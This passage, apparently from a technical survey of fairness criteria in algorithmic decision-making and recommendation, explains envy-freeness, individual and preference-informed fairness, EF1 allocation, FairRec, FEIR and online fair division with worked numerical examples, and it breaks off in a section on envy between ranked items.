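Suriyakumar and colleagues interpret the classifier comparison as a requirement that nobody should expect a more accurate prediction by misreporting their group. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) let people change their behaviour as well. Each person in their model knows their own circumstances and the algorithm when choosing how to behave, but the algorithm receives only an imperfect signal of that behaviour. An algorithm is envy-free if no person, whatever their circumstances, would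 expect to do better in the other group. This condition must hold for each individual, so one person's envy can't be offset by another's contentment with their own group.

Suppose a bank approves everyone whose records suggest that they save regularly. The records are right 90% of the time for group X and 70% of the time for group Y. A loan is worth 1 to everybody, and saving costs a person c.

| | Expected payoff in X | Expected payoff in Y |
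|---|---|---|
| **Saves** | 0.9 − c | 0.7 − c |
| **Doesn't save** | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A member of Y with c = 0.5 would get 0.2 by saving, so she doesn't save and gets 0.3. If she joined X and still didn't save, she would get only 0.1. But in X she would choose to save and get 0.4, so she envies X by 0.1. Members of X can also envy Y. When c = 0.9, saving isn't worthwhile in either group, so a member of X gets 0.1 and envies the 0.3 she would get in Y.

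The bank applies the same rule to both groups, so it passes preferred treatment. It fails Patty and Penn's test because they assume that someone who changes group also takes on the accuracy of the new group's records. If people kept the accuracy of their own records, nobody in this example would envy anyone. The assumption is right if the bank collects worse data on Y, but wrong if the data are poor because of something about the applicant that would stay the same in either group.

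Patty and Penn prove that, with two possible decisions and preferences that don't depend on group, an algorithm is envy-free if and only if it satisfies equalized odds, where the true outcome is the behaviour people choose. The bank could achieve this by randomly reversing a quarter of its decisions about X, so that savers in both groups had a 70% chance of a loan and everyone else had a 30% chance. But a member of X with c = 0.5 would then stop saving, and her payoff would drop from 0.4 to 0.3. Better records for Y would remove the envy without this side effect.

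People might also want to change group *after* the decision, when others draw conclusions from it. If a decision has the same consequences in both groups, avoiding this kind of envy requires predictive parity, meaning that a given decision is equally good evidence of behaviour in each group. Equalized odds and predictive parity are incompatible except in special cases, so an algorithm usually can't prevent both kinds of envy.

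With three or more possible decisions, the absence of envy between groups no longer guarantees equalized odds. In Patty and Penn's counterexample, people care about only one of the decisions, and the algorithm makes many more mistakes among the other decisions for one group. Error rates therefore differ between the groups, but nobody wants to change group because nobody minds those mistakes.

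## What if some people are better qualified than others?

The envy test doesn't account for merit. If everybody wants a loan or bail, a decision-maker who must avoid all envy has to ignore differences in risk. The usual fix is to permit envy between people who differ in relevant ways, but then someone has to decide how different any two people are.

### Everyone wants the loan

A bank can avoid envy among applicants only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan. If a loan is worth 1 and a rejection 0, each person's expected utility is their chance of approval, so any difference in chances makes someone envious. This holds even if one applicant is certain to repay and another to default. Tolerating a little envy barely helps, because a tolerance of 0.05 lets two applicants' chances differ by at most five percentage points.

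Balcan and Noothigattu accept this limit. They call such cases "degenerate" and recommend envy-freeness only where there are many possible outcomes and people's tastes differ. But Kim and colleagues point out that the problem can also arise with many outcomes. If a hundred people agree on which outcome is best, an envy-free system can't give it to one of them without giving it to all.

Balcan and Noothigattu's partial answer is that qualifications can affect utilities. Someone gains little from seeing an ad for a credit card that the bank would refuse them, so they have little reason to envy people who see it. This answer doesn't extend to the bank's decision on the application, because an applicant with a bad credit record still wants the card.

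### Similar people, similar outcomes

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had already proposed individual fairness, which allows for differences between people. In the earlier notation, it requires that

D(π(i), π(j)) ≤ d(i, j) for all people i and j,

where D compares the two people's outcome distributions and the similarity metric d runs from 0, for people who are alike for the task, to 1. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: it limits how quickly outcomes can change as people change. With total variation as D, loan applicants at a distance of 0.1 can have chances of approval of 60% and 70%, but not 60% and 75%.

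Total variation allows large relative differences in the probability of rare outcomes. At a distance of 0.1, one student could have a 10% chance of a scholarship and another no chance. Dwork and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter measure, which limits the ratio between two people's probabilities of any outcome. At a distance of 0.1, the ratio can't exceed about 1.1.

With either measure, the decision-maker can find the fair policy with the lowest loss by solving a linear program. A fair policy always exists, because treating everybody identically satisfies the condition.

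Individual fairness permits decisions based on merit but doesn't require them. Its similarity metric is symmetric, so it measures how different two applicants are but not which is better qualified. A bank that lent only to people unlikely to repay could satisfy the criterion as easily as a bank that did the opposite. Dwork and colleagues intended this freedom, since one advertiser may want customers with poor credit and another may want customers with good credit.

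The criterion also has the opposite fault to envy-freeness, because it ignores what people want. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a university that arranges interviews for software jobs and judges students by their grades. In the version below, Ivy, Jack and Kate have equally good grades and Liam has much worse ones. The utilities are invented but match the preference order in the original. Having no interview is worth 0 to everybody.

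| | Interview with X | Interview with Y | Interview with Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value to Ivy** | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Value to Jack** | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Value to Kate** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Value to Liam** | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Sending Ivy to X, Jack to Y and Kate to Z would give a total utility of 3, but it would violate individual fairness. The three students are at distance 0 from one another, so they must all have the same chance of each interview, which makes their total utility at most 1.8. If the university drew lots for the three interviews, there would be a one in six chance that all three students got their last choice.

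The obvious plan is envy-free until Liam is added. If he gets no interview, he envies Ivy, and only an interview with X would satisfy him. Kim and colleagues think it is fair to prefer Ivy, especially if interviews are limited.

### Combining merit and preferences

Their solution, *preference-informed individual fairness*, allows departures from individual fairness that suit the people concerned. For every pair of people i and j, there must be some alternative distribution p that i could have received, such that

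D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j), and i likes π(i) at least as much as p.

The first condition makes p an outcome that would have been individually fair to i, given what j got. The second means i has no reason to prefer p to their own outcome. The alternative p can be different for every pair, and nobody actually receives it.

The distance between Ivy and Jack is 0, so the alternative in Ivy's comparison with Jack must be Jack's own outcome, the interview with Y. Ivy prefers X, so this comparison passes. The same reasoning applies to the other comparisons among Ivy, Jack and Kate, so all three can have their favourites.

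The more Liam differs from Ivy, the less the university owes him. The definition requires only that he not prefer *some* fair alternative to his own outcome, so we can use the alternative he likes least. With total variation and expected utilities, we find it by taking Ivy's outcome and moving a probability of d, Liam's distance from Ivy, from X to no interview. If d is 0.6, this leaves a 40% chance of interviewing with X, which is worth 0.4 to him. The university must give him something at least that good, such as the same 40% chance or a certain interview with Y. If d is 1, it owes him nothing.

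Both older criteria imply the new one. The alternative can be i's own outcome if the policy is individually fair, or j's outcome if it is envy-free. The new definition reduces to envy-freeness if all distances are 0, and to individual fairness if everybody wants a loan and nothing else matters. In the loan case, two people's chances can differ, but by no more than the distance between them, so the bank no longer has to treat safe and risky applicants alike.

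A decision-maker can enforce the criterion with a convex program, which standard software can solve efficiently. The unknowns are everyone's outcome probabilities and, for each ordered pair of people, the probabilities in the alternative p. If D is total variation, the first condition becomes a set of linear inequalities. The second is a single inequality,

Σ π(i)_c · uᵢ(c) ≥ Σ p_c · uᵢ(c), summed over all outcomes c.

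The program can then minimize any convex loss, but it is still large. With 1,000 people and ten outcomes, the alternatives alone require about 10 million probabilities, while the envy-free linear program needed 10,000 in total.

Kim and colleagues show that the program also works if i counts as liking one distribution at least as much as another only when the first gives i at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility. This version needs only each person's ranking of the outcomes, which is much easier to collect than utilities. It doesn't cover people who want a varied set of outcomes, or who want two things only if they can have both.

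The 2021 paper *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings* applies the definition to assigning doctors and adds a relaxed version. Kim and colleagues left open whether a policy that satisfies the definition on a sample would also approximately satisfy it for new people.

### The cost of ignoring preferences

Individual fairness can waste most of the utility a system could provide. Suppose 1,000 people are all alike according to the metric and there are ten outcomes. Each outcome is the favourite of 100 people, who value it at 1 and everything else at 0. Giving everybody their favourite yields a total utility of 1,000. Individual fairness requires the same distribution over outcomes for everybody, and any such distribution yields an expected total of 100.

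Kim and colleagues prove that, with expected utilities and k outcomes, the best total under individual fairness can be smaller by a factor of k. The gap can't be larger, because giving everybody the single outcome with the highest total always achieves at least 1/k of the larger total.

If utility functions can take any form, the factor can equal the number of *people*. This result relies on strange preferences, where each person wants one particular lottery over outcomes and values every other lottery at 0. For example, someone might assign a value of 1 to a 50/50 lottery and 0 to a 51/49 lottery over the same two outcomes. The factor based on outcomes is therefore more relevant.

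One might object that a metric is bad if it treats people with such different tastes as identical. Kim and colleagues also find this unsatisfying, so they construct another example, about online advertising, where each ad can have its own metric. Suppose that a general ad is worth 0.01 to each of 100 people, and that a specialist job ad is worth 1 to one of them and nothing to the rest. For each ad, the distance between two people is the difference in how much they value it.

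The best policy shows the specialist ad to the specialist and the general ad to the other 99 people, for a total of 1.99. But all 100 people are alike with respect to the general ad, so individual fairness requires that they see it equally often. If the specialist sees the specialist ad some fraction of the time, the other 99 must miss the general ad just as often. The total therefore can't exceed 1. With more ads, the ratio of the best total to the best individually fair total can get arbitrarily close to the number of ads.

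Preference-informed fairness avoids this loss because it always permits giving everybody their favourite. Envy-freeness permits this too, so the theorem is an argument against individual fairness, but not for preferring preference-informed fairness to envy-freeness. Neither criterion guarantees the best policy, since a decision-maker with other aims may choose a much worse one that is also permitted.

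### Allowing envy up to a distance

A simpler repair starts from envy-freeness and subtracts the distance. A policy satisfies *metric envy-freeness* if

uᵢ(π(i)) ≥ uᵢ(π(j)) − d(i, j) for all people i and j.

Person i may envy person j by up to the distance between them. For loans, this again means that two people's chances of getting one can differ by at most that distance. If expected utilities lie between 0 and 1, any policy that satisfies preference-informed fairness also satisfies this condition, because moving a probability of d from some outcomes to others can't lower anyone's expected utility by more than d.

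The reverse is false. Kim and colleagues give an example with two people at a distance of 0.5:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| **Value to person 1** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Value to person 2** | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the system gives B to person 1 and A to person 2. Each gets 0.5 from their own outcome and would get 1 from the other's, so both would gladly swap. But each person's envy is exactly 0.5, so the policy satisfies metric envy-freeness.

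The policy fails preference-informed fairness. The least attractive fair alternative for person 1 is A half the time and B half the time, which is worth 0.75, but person 1 gets only 0.5. The policy also fails individual fairness, because it gives completely different outcomes to two people who are not completely different.

Part of the problem is that metric envy-freeness subtracts a distance between people from a utility, so the result depends on the scale of the utilities. If each person's worst outcome counted as 0 instead of 0.5, both would envy the other by 1 and the policy would fail. Rescaling doesn't always help, though. Suppose we add an outcome C that both people value at 1, and each values their own outcome at 0 and the other's at 0.5. Both people's utilities now range from 0 to 1 and both still want to swap, but the policy still satisfies metric envy-freeness. Preference-informed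 fairness doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on which of two distributions a person prefers.

It can't always prevent such waste either. If the two people were at a distance of 1, it would let the system give each of them the other's favourite. When two people are different enough, none of the criteria that use a metric compares their outcomes.

### Who decides who is similar?

Both repairs bring back the similarity metric that envy-freeness was meant to avoid, and they also require people's preferences. Balcan and Noothigattu doubted that anyone could find even a credible approximation to such a metric, and they thought it was unclear what data anyone could learn it from.

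Dwork and colleagues say that obtaining a metric is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They note that institutions already use rough metrics, such as credit scores, and that some college admissions offices adjust theirs by adding points to the test scores of disadvantaged students.

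A public metric would at least make such choices visible. US law offers little guidance about what such a metric should contain. According to *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), no federal or state statute or regulation has yet put individual fairness into practice.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 234 people to judge pairs of real defendants with similar criminal histories, where a model had rated one defendant low-risk and the other high-risk. Some participants also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. Participants called the different ratings fair in 54% of cases when they saw only the criminal histories, 56% with race, 54% with sex and 58% with age. None of the differences between these percentages was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless conclude, based partly on legal arguments and participants'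 written reasons, that a metric should consider age and sex but ignore race.

The 54% figure is perhaps the more troubling result. These pairs were supposed to be similar, yet participants accepted opposite ratings for them more often than not. Either they didn't think the defendants were similar enough, or they didn't share the principle that similar people should get similar outcomes.

### Learning a metric from judgments

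Researchers usually collect this data by asking people to compare cases. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, asks a "fairness arbiter" mostly easy questions, such as whether person a is more like b or c, and only a few hard ones about exact distances.

Ilvento's method picks a reference person r and estimates the distance d(x, y) between two people x and y as |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|. By the triangle inequality, the estimate can't exceed the true distance. An underestimate is safe, because a policy that is fair for smaller distances is also fair for larger ones. But the estimate may be far too small. Two people who are equally far from r get an estimated distance of 0, however different they are. Ilvento reduces this problem by combining the estimates from several reference people.

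Her main results assume a single arbiter without explicit biases who never changes their mind, or several who always agree. Real people are less consistent. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) asked 20 former jurors about 200 defendants. Of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, one juror granted bail to 76.5% and others granted it to none.

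Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, assume that judges share one true metric but sometimes answer wrongly, most often when the comparison is close. They prove their estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people grows. In their experiments, classifiers trained on the estimated metric were almost exactly as fair when measured by the true one.

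But the true metric and the answers were both computer-generated. The synthetic datasets had 120 people and used half of all possible comparisons, or about 840,000 answers, which is more than any panel could provide. Random mistakes are also easier to average out than real disagreement about what should count.

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, measured that disagreement. He split the metric into two questions: which defendants are similar, and how far apart the risk scores of similar defendants may be. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.51 to 0.55 for similarity but only 0.40 to 0.43 for the acceptable gap. The typical acceptable gap was about 0.04 for a panel of Black respondents and 0.06 for a panel of white respondents, though the data don't clearly establish a difference between the panels.

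Even if people agreed on a gap, a rule that applied only to scores could leave unfair decisions unchanged. Shah took a model that broke the limits for 22% of similar pairs and moved all its scores nine-tenths of the way towards 1/2. This removed the violations but didn't change any decision that depended on whether a score was above 1/2. Those decisions would still violate Dwork and colleagues' definition if D compared decisions instead of scores, because a defendant just above the threshold and one just below it get opposite results.

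Satisfying everyone's idea of similarity can also require much larger changes to scores than satisfying any one idea. Suppose four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and similar people's scores may differ by at most 1/6. One panel thinks that the first two are similar and the last two are similar. Another thinks that only the middle two are. We can satisfy either panel alone without changing any score by more than 1/12. Satisfying both links all four people in a chain, so the first and last scores can differ by at most 1/2. At least one of them must then change by 1/4 or more, which is three times as much. Shah proves that with n people, this factor can be as large as n − 1.

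## What changes when users compete for the same items?

Jobs, rooms and dates are rival goods, unlike songs, so a system can't give everyone their favourite when two people want the same one. If Ana and Cleo both want the only spare room in a house, whoever misses out will envy the other. The landlord could toss a coin, which gives them an equal chance and so no reason for envy beforehand, but the loser will still envy the winner afterwards. Leaving the room empty would prevent envy, but only by levelling down, since neither of them would get the room.

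### Envy up to one item

Since exact envy-freeness may not exist for indivisible goods, researchers usually settle for *envy-freeness up to one item*, or EF1. Bu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Division with Prioritized Agents*, trace it to papers by Lipton and colleagues in 2004 and Budish in 2011. Let Aᵢ be the bundle of items that person i receives and vᵢ the value that i puts on a bundle. The allocation is EF1 if, for all people i and j, either Aⱼ is empty or it contains some item g such that

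vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g).

An allocation is envy-free up to one item (EF1) if any envy would disappear once we removed one item from the envied person's bundle. Giving Ana the spare room satisfies EF1, because her bundle is empty without it. Every allocation in which nobody gets more than one item is EF1 for the same reason, so the criterion is useless for dividing jobs or rooms when each person gets at most one.

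Suppose Ana and Cleo share four interview slots, and the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its slots.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value to Ana** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Value to Cleo** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the *round-robin* method, people take turns picking their favourite remaining item. If Ana goes first, she takes slot 1, Cleo takes slot 2, Ana takes slot 3 and Cleo gets slot 4. Ana values her own slots at 1.4 and Cleo's at 0.8, so she doesn't envy Cleo. Cleo values her own slots at 0.9 and Ana's at 1.3, so she envies Ana by 0.4. Without slot 1, Ana's bundle would be worth 0.4 to Cleo, which is less than her own 0.9, so the allocation is EF1.

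This always works when the value of a set of items is the sum of the values of the items in it. Whatever Ana picks in one round was still available when Cleo picked in the round before, so Cleo likes her own earlier pick at least as much. Only Ana's first pick has no earlier pick of Cleo's to match it, and that is the item we remove. Ana never envies Cleo, because Ana picks before Cleo in every round.

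EF1 can still be a poor substitute for envy-freeness. If Ana took slots 2 and 3 and Cleo took slots 1 and 4, neither would envy the other, and the total value would still be 2.3. Round-robin does not produce this allocation, whoever picks first.

The argument also fails when items interact, for instance when two interviews clash. For such cases, Bu and colleagues describe another procedure, which gives each new item to somebody whom nobody envies. If there is no such person, some people must form a circle in which each envies the next, and they can all gain if each takes the next person's bundle.

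### Promising every producer an audience

Restaurant listings aren't scarce, but a platform can make them scarce by promising every restaurant an audience. Biswas, Patro and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Fair Recommendation in Two-sided Platforms*, do this with an algorithm called FairRec, which they first published in 2020. They wanted to protect producers from being ignored. When they simulated recommending the 20 most relevant businesses to each of 11,172 Google Local users in New York, the least visible half of the 855 businesses got only 5% of the exposure. (With a different way of scoring relevance, they got 32%.)

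With m customers, n products and k recommendations per customer, an equal share of exposure is mk/n. FairRec promises each product

ℓ = αmk/n, rounded down,

where the platform chooses α between 0 and 1. For the Google data, an equal share is 261 customers, so α = 0.5 promises each business 130. Somebody then has to see the unpopular businesses, and FairRec tries to share that burden fairly.

FairRec starts by making ℓ copies of each product. Customers take turns receiving the remaining copy most relevant to them, but nobody can receive the same product twice. This continues until the copies run out or the next customer already has every product that is left. FairRec then lifts the limit on copies and fills the remaining places on each customer's list with the products most relevant to that customer.

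If ℓ is at least 1, every product reaches at least one customer, and at least a fraction 1 − ℓ/(m + 1) of products get all the exposure they were promised. That is about 99% of businesses in the Google example. The guarantee is much weaker on the Last.fm dataset, which has about nine times as many artists as users. Even with 20 recommendations per user, an equal share is only two listeners per artist, and with fewer than ten recommendations the share rounds down to zero.

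Biswas and colleagues claim that FairRec always produces an EF1 allocation for customers. This is wrong, because the usual proof for round-robin doesn't account for the ban on duplicates. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo pick in that order from six restaurants, A to F. There are two copies of each restaurant, and each person's list has four places. Ana ranks the restaurants in alphabetical order, and Ben likes A and B best, followed by E and F.

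| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value to Cleo** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Ana's list** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| **Ben's list** | Yes | Yes | | | Yes | Yes |
| **Cleo's list** | | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ana and Ben take both copies of A in the first round and both copies of B in the second, while Cleo takes C and then D. Ana then takes the other copies of C and D. Cleo values her own list at 1.3 and Ana's at 2.7. Even without C, she would value Ana's list at 1.8, so the allocation isn't EF1. The proof assumes that any item Ana takes in round three is one Cleo could have taken in round two. But Ana takes C in round three, and Cleo couldn't take it in round two because she already had it.

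The failure may be rare in practice, since average envy in the experiments was close to zero. Customers also lost little relevance. With α = 0.5 on one version of the Google data, lists kept 98.3% of the highest possible relevance, and 99% of businesses got the promised exposure. Popular producers had larger losses. With α = 1, producers lost up to 20% of their original exposure on average, counting those that gained exposure as losing nothing.

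All of this assumes that estimated relevance matches true preference. In the version of the Google data that gave the 98.3% figure, a business's relevance is its average rating divided by its distance from the customer, so any two customers in the same place are assigned identical preferences. Biswas and colleagues object to allocating exposure to producers by estimated relevance, arguing that the estimates are noisy and may favour popular products. The same objection applies to their own measure of what customers lose.

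A variant called FairRecPlus passes lists around circles of envious customers after each round. It reduced envy further but barely changed relevance, which rose from 98.34% to 98.41%. Its worst-case running time grows with the fourth power of the number of customers, which is a lot of computation for these gains.

### When a stronger rival sees the same job

As Li, Kang and colleagues (2023) point out in *FEIR*, FairRec's customers don't compete for the items they see. Job seekers do, so showing everyone their favourite vacancies prevents envy but still leaves employers rejecting most of the applicants. A test for envy doesn't detect this problem because many people can be shown the same vacancy even when they can't all get the job.

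Li and colleagues therefore add a measure of *inferiority*. Let S(i, j) be person i's suitability for job j. The inferiority of person i to person i′ is

Σ max(0, S(i′, j) − S(i, j)), summed over the jobs j that the site recommends to both.

It is zero if the two people see different jobs, or if i is at least as suitable as the other person for every job they share. Their example has two users and three items, shown in the table below as job seekers and jobs.

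| | Clerk | Analyst | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utility to Mia** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Utility to Noah** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| **Mia's suitability** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **Noah's suitability** | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Showing the designer job to both Mia and Noah causes no envy, but Mia's inferiority to Noah is 0.4. Showing Mia the clerk job and Noah the analyst job removes the inferiority, but then Mia envies Noah by 0.4. Showing the clerk job to both avoids both problems, but neither wants it.

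The site could show Mia the designer job and Noah the analyst job, so that each sees their favourite and has no rival for it. These options therefore don't really involve the trade-off that Li and colleagues use them to illustrate.

Even under that option, Mia would do better with Noah's recommendation if suitability is the chance of getting a job, as Li and colleagues suggest. The designer job is then worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to her in expectation, and the analyst job 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. FEIR counts her as free of envy because its measure of envy values a job she probably won't get as if she already had it. Inferiority doesn't detect the problem either, since it only compares her with rivals on the site.

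Reducing envy and inferiority is hard to do directly, because top-ten lists change in sudden jumps, like the outcomes of Balcan and Noothigattu's linear rules. Li and colleagues get round this by treating each list as k random draws, where P(i, j) is the probability of drawing job j for person i. The expected envy of i toward i′ is then

k · Σ (P(i′, j) − P(i, j)) · U(i, j), summed over all jobs j,

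where U(i, j) is the utility of job j to i. The chance that job j appears at least once on i's list is 1 − (1 − P(i, j))ᵏ. Multiplying the suitability gap for each job by this chance for both people, and adding up, gives expected inferiority. Both quantities change smoothly with the probabilities. FEIR can therefore use gradient descent to minimize

w₁ · envy + w₂ · inferiority − w₃ · utility,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the trade-off, and negative envy counts as zero. It starts from the scores of any existing recommender and finally shows each person the k jobs with the highest probabilities.

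On data from the job site CareerBuilder, with ten jobs recommended per person, FEIR cut the sum of envy and inferiority to 14% of its level under ordinary recommendations, while keeping at least 95% of the utility. A method that spreads recommendations evenly across jobs cut it to 32%. With 100 jobs per person, the two methods were nearly equal, at 37% and 39%. FEIR did worse than this method on a large Chinese dataset when it trained on samples of users.

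Spreading people evenly across items limits how many rivals each person faces, while FEIR limits how much better suited those rivals are. With an even spread, someone with a suitability of 0.7 may face a single rival at 0.99. FEIR might instead give them three rivals at 0.69, 0.74 and 0.8, which Li and colleagues reasonably consider a better chance.

The main weakness of the experiments is that all the real datasets had only one score for each person and job, so the researchers used that score as both utility and suitability. The most interesting case for FEIR is people who want jobs they are unlikely to get, and only one small synthetic dataset, with 50 people and 50 items, included them. Nobody checked whether lower inferiority led to more people being hired.

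### Learning preferences while dividing goods

A food bank that starts supplying a new pantry doesn't know what the pantry's visitors like and can only find out by delivering food. In *Honor Among Bandits*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang study a version of this problem in which T items of a few types arrive one at a time in random order. The food bank must allocate each item immediately and then sees how much the recipient valued it. It never learns what the item would have been worth to anyone else.

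Let μᵢₖ be person i's average value for type k, and let Xᵢₖ be the probability that i gets the next item if it is of type k. If all types are equally common, the allocation is *envy-free in expectation* when

Σ Xᵢₖ · μᵢₖ ≥ Σ Xⱼₖ · μᵢₖ for all people i and j,

with both sums over the types k. This must hold before every item, so nobody would ever prefer somebody else's lottery.

An even lottery satisfies the condition whatever people's values are, so the food bank can experiment without being unfair. The algorithm, a type called *explore-then-commit*, gives out the first T^(2/3) items by even lottery (10,000 out of a million) and uses the results to estimate everyone's values, with a margin of error. It then picks the allocation with the highest estimated total value among those that would be envy-free for *every* set of values within the margins, and uses it for all the remaining items.

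The best allocation often leaves someone exactly indifferent between their own lottery and another person's, so even a tiny error could create envy. The researchers prove that there is always an allocation nearly as good in which small errors don't create envy, because for every pair of people, either the first prefers their own lottery by a clear margin or both have the same lottery.

After T^(2/3) items, the estimates are off by about T^(−1/3), and the loss per item is about the same size. The total loss over T items compared with the best envy-free allocation, called the *regret*, is therefore about T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. But this bound also grows exponentially with the number of people, so it is of little use for a food bank with hundreds of pantries.

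No algorithm can do much better as T grows. Suppose one pantry values bread at 2 and fruit at 3, and another values bread at 1 and fruit at either 1 or 1.01. If fruit is worth 1 to the second pantry, the best plan sends it all the bread and sends the first pantry all the fruit. If fruit is worth 1.01, this plan makes the second pantry envious. Telling the two cases apart takes roughly 10,000 deliveries of fruit to the second pantry, and each delivery wastes 2 units of value if fruit is worth only 1 there.

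*Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning* shows that *proportionality*, a weaker criterion than envy-freeness, is easier to learn. Proportionality requires only that everyone expects at least as much value as they would from an even lottery. If each person's values sum to 1, regret over T items can then grow with √T instead of T^(2/3), but a √T rate is impossible for envy-freeness. For a million items this suggests a loss of 1,000 instead of 10,000, but the bound also contains a factor of n⁵m³ for n people and m item types. With three people and three types, that factor is 6,561, which makes the bound larger than the number of items.

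Even a fair lottery can leave people envious by chance, and when the food bank doesn't know people's values, no algorithm can reliably keep that envy below the order of √T. If the food bank could see everyone's values for each item before allocating it, and those values were random, it could nearly eliminate the final envy.

Other work changes what the algorithm can observe or assume. *Keep Everyone Happy* (2024) deals with many items that each have only a few copies, so the algorithm can't try every item on every person and instead predicts utilities from features of the person and the item. In *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (2026), the algorithm proposes a whole allocation and learns either that the allocation is acceptable or which constraint it violates. This is much less work for people than stating values for everything.

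Fairness guarantees can depend heavily on the assumption that items arrive at random. *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division* shows that if an adversary can choose each item in response to earlier allocations, no algorithm can guarantee even a relaxed form of proportionality. This is true even if at most two people want any given item.

### Dividing by inaccurate values

Many systems have only rough estimates of people's values and must divide all the items at once. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (Dang, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies the simple rule of giving each item to the person with the highest estimated value for it, which maximizes estimated welfare. The paper proves that, with m items, the resulting allocation is envy-free with probability at least 1 − O(1/m), provided that m is large enough compared with the number of people.

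Envy becomes less common as the number of items grows because people tend to value the items they win more than the items they lose, however noisy the estimates are. Suppose two people's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and noise decides who gets nine items in ten. Each person values the items they win at about 0.517 on average and the items they lose at about 0.483. With 100 items, people expect to prefer their own bundle by only 1.7, while chance typically moves the difference by about 6, so envy is common. With 10,000 items, they expect to prefer it by 167, while chance typically moves the difference by only about 58.

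The theorem assumes that everyone's values for every item are independent draws from the same distribution, and likewise for the errors. This rules out jobs that everybody wants and people who tend to give higher scores than others. If all of Cleo's estimates were ten times as high as Ana's, the rule would give Cleo nearly everything.

Dang and colleagues' second result allows some items to be popular with everyone. They use a linear program to find an allocation in which people prefer their own bundles by a wide margin, so that small errors can't reverse the preference. The method requires that no two people have the same tastes up to scale, and that the errors stay below a limit that depends on how values are distributed.

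Without any assumptions about how values arise, the guarantee is much weaker. If every estimate is within ε of the truth and no item is worth more than b, round-robin limits envy to 2ε · ⌈m/n⌉ + b for m items and n people, where ⌈m/n⌉ is m/n rounded up. No deterministic method can guarantee less than 2εm/n, because the estimates may overrate all of a person's own items and underrate everyone else's. With 20 items each, values up to 1 and errors of up to 0.05, the round-robin limit is 3, three times the most any item can be worth. Similar errors in FairRec's relevance scores could leave a customer with much more envy than one would calculate from the scores.

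More data can reduce the errors, and a system may not need data on every item. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods via Noisy Queries*, study two people and m items, where each query returns a noisy value of one item for both people. Let Δ be the margin by which both people prefer their own bundle under the best allocation. The researchers show that an algorithm needs about m^2.5/Δ² queries, ignoring constants and logarithms, unless Δ is very small. For a million items and a margin of 100,000, that is about 100,000 queries, so the algorithm never queries most items. Estimating every item separately would take about 100 million queries. But the number of queries grows without limit as Δ approaches zero, which happens when the two people have nearly the same tastes.

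## Can the recommended items envy each other?

A recommender also affects the people behind the items, such as sellers, authors and job candidates. The envy test applies to them too. One candidate envies another if the first would do better with the second's places in employers' rankings. Items don't have preferences, so "one item envies another" is shorthand for this comparison.

### Exposure and impact

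Items compete for scarce exposure. A site can play the same song to a million listeners, but each listener's list has only one first place. Researchers usually assume that a user looks at rank k with a probability e(k) that falls as k grows. If e(k) = 1/k, a song in fourth place gets a quarter of the attention it would get in first place. A list of five songs then provides about 2.3 units of exposure in total for the whole catalogue.

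A site can easily divide exposure between two candidates, for example by ranking one first 30% of the time and the other first 70% of the time. It therefore doesn't have to settle for envy-freeness up to one item, a weaker criterion for goods that are hard to divide, such as a spare room.

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, argue that sellers care less about exposure than about its results. A nurse gains more from being seen by a hospital than by a bank. They therefore define an item's *impact*, which weights exposure by relevance. Let r(m, i) be the relevance of item i to user m, and let X(m, j, k) be the probability that the site puts item j at rank k for user m. With item j's places, item i would have an impact of

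Impᵢ(Xⱼ) = Σ e(k) · r(m, i) · X(m, j, k), summed over all users m and ranks k.

The ranking policy is envy-free for items if Impᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ Impᵢ(Xⱼ) for all items i and j. Saito and Joachims add two conditions. No item should have less impact than a random order would give it, since its seller might then leave the platform. And the site shouldn't be able to raise one item's impact without lowering another's.

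### Exposure in proportion to merit

Most earlier methods gave each item exposure in proportion to its merit, meaning its total relevance to all users. Saito and Joachims show that this can leave envy between items, using an example with two users and two items. Here the users are employers and the items are job candidates, Rosa and Sam. Rosa's relevance is 0.8 to the first employer and 0.5 to the second, and Sam's is 0.3 and 0.4. Each employer looks only at the top-ranked candidate.

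| Policy | First employer sees | Second employer sees | Rosa's impact | Sam's impact | Sam's impact with Rosa's places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best for employers** | Rosa | Rosa | 1.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
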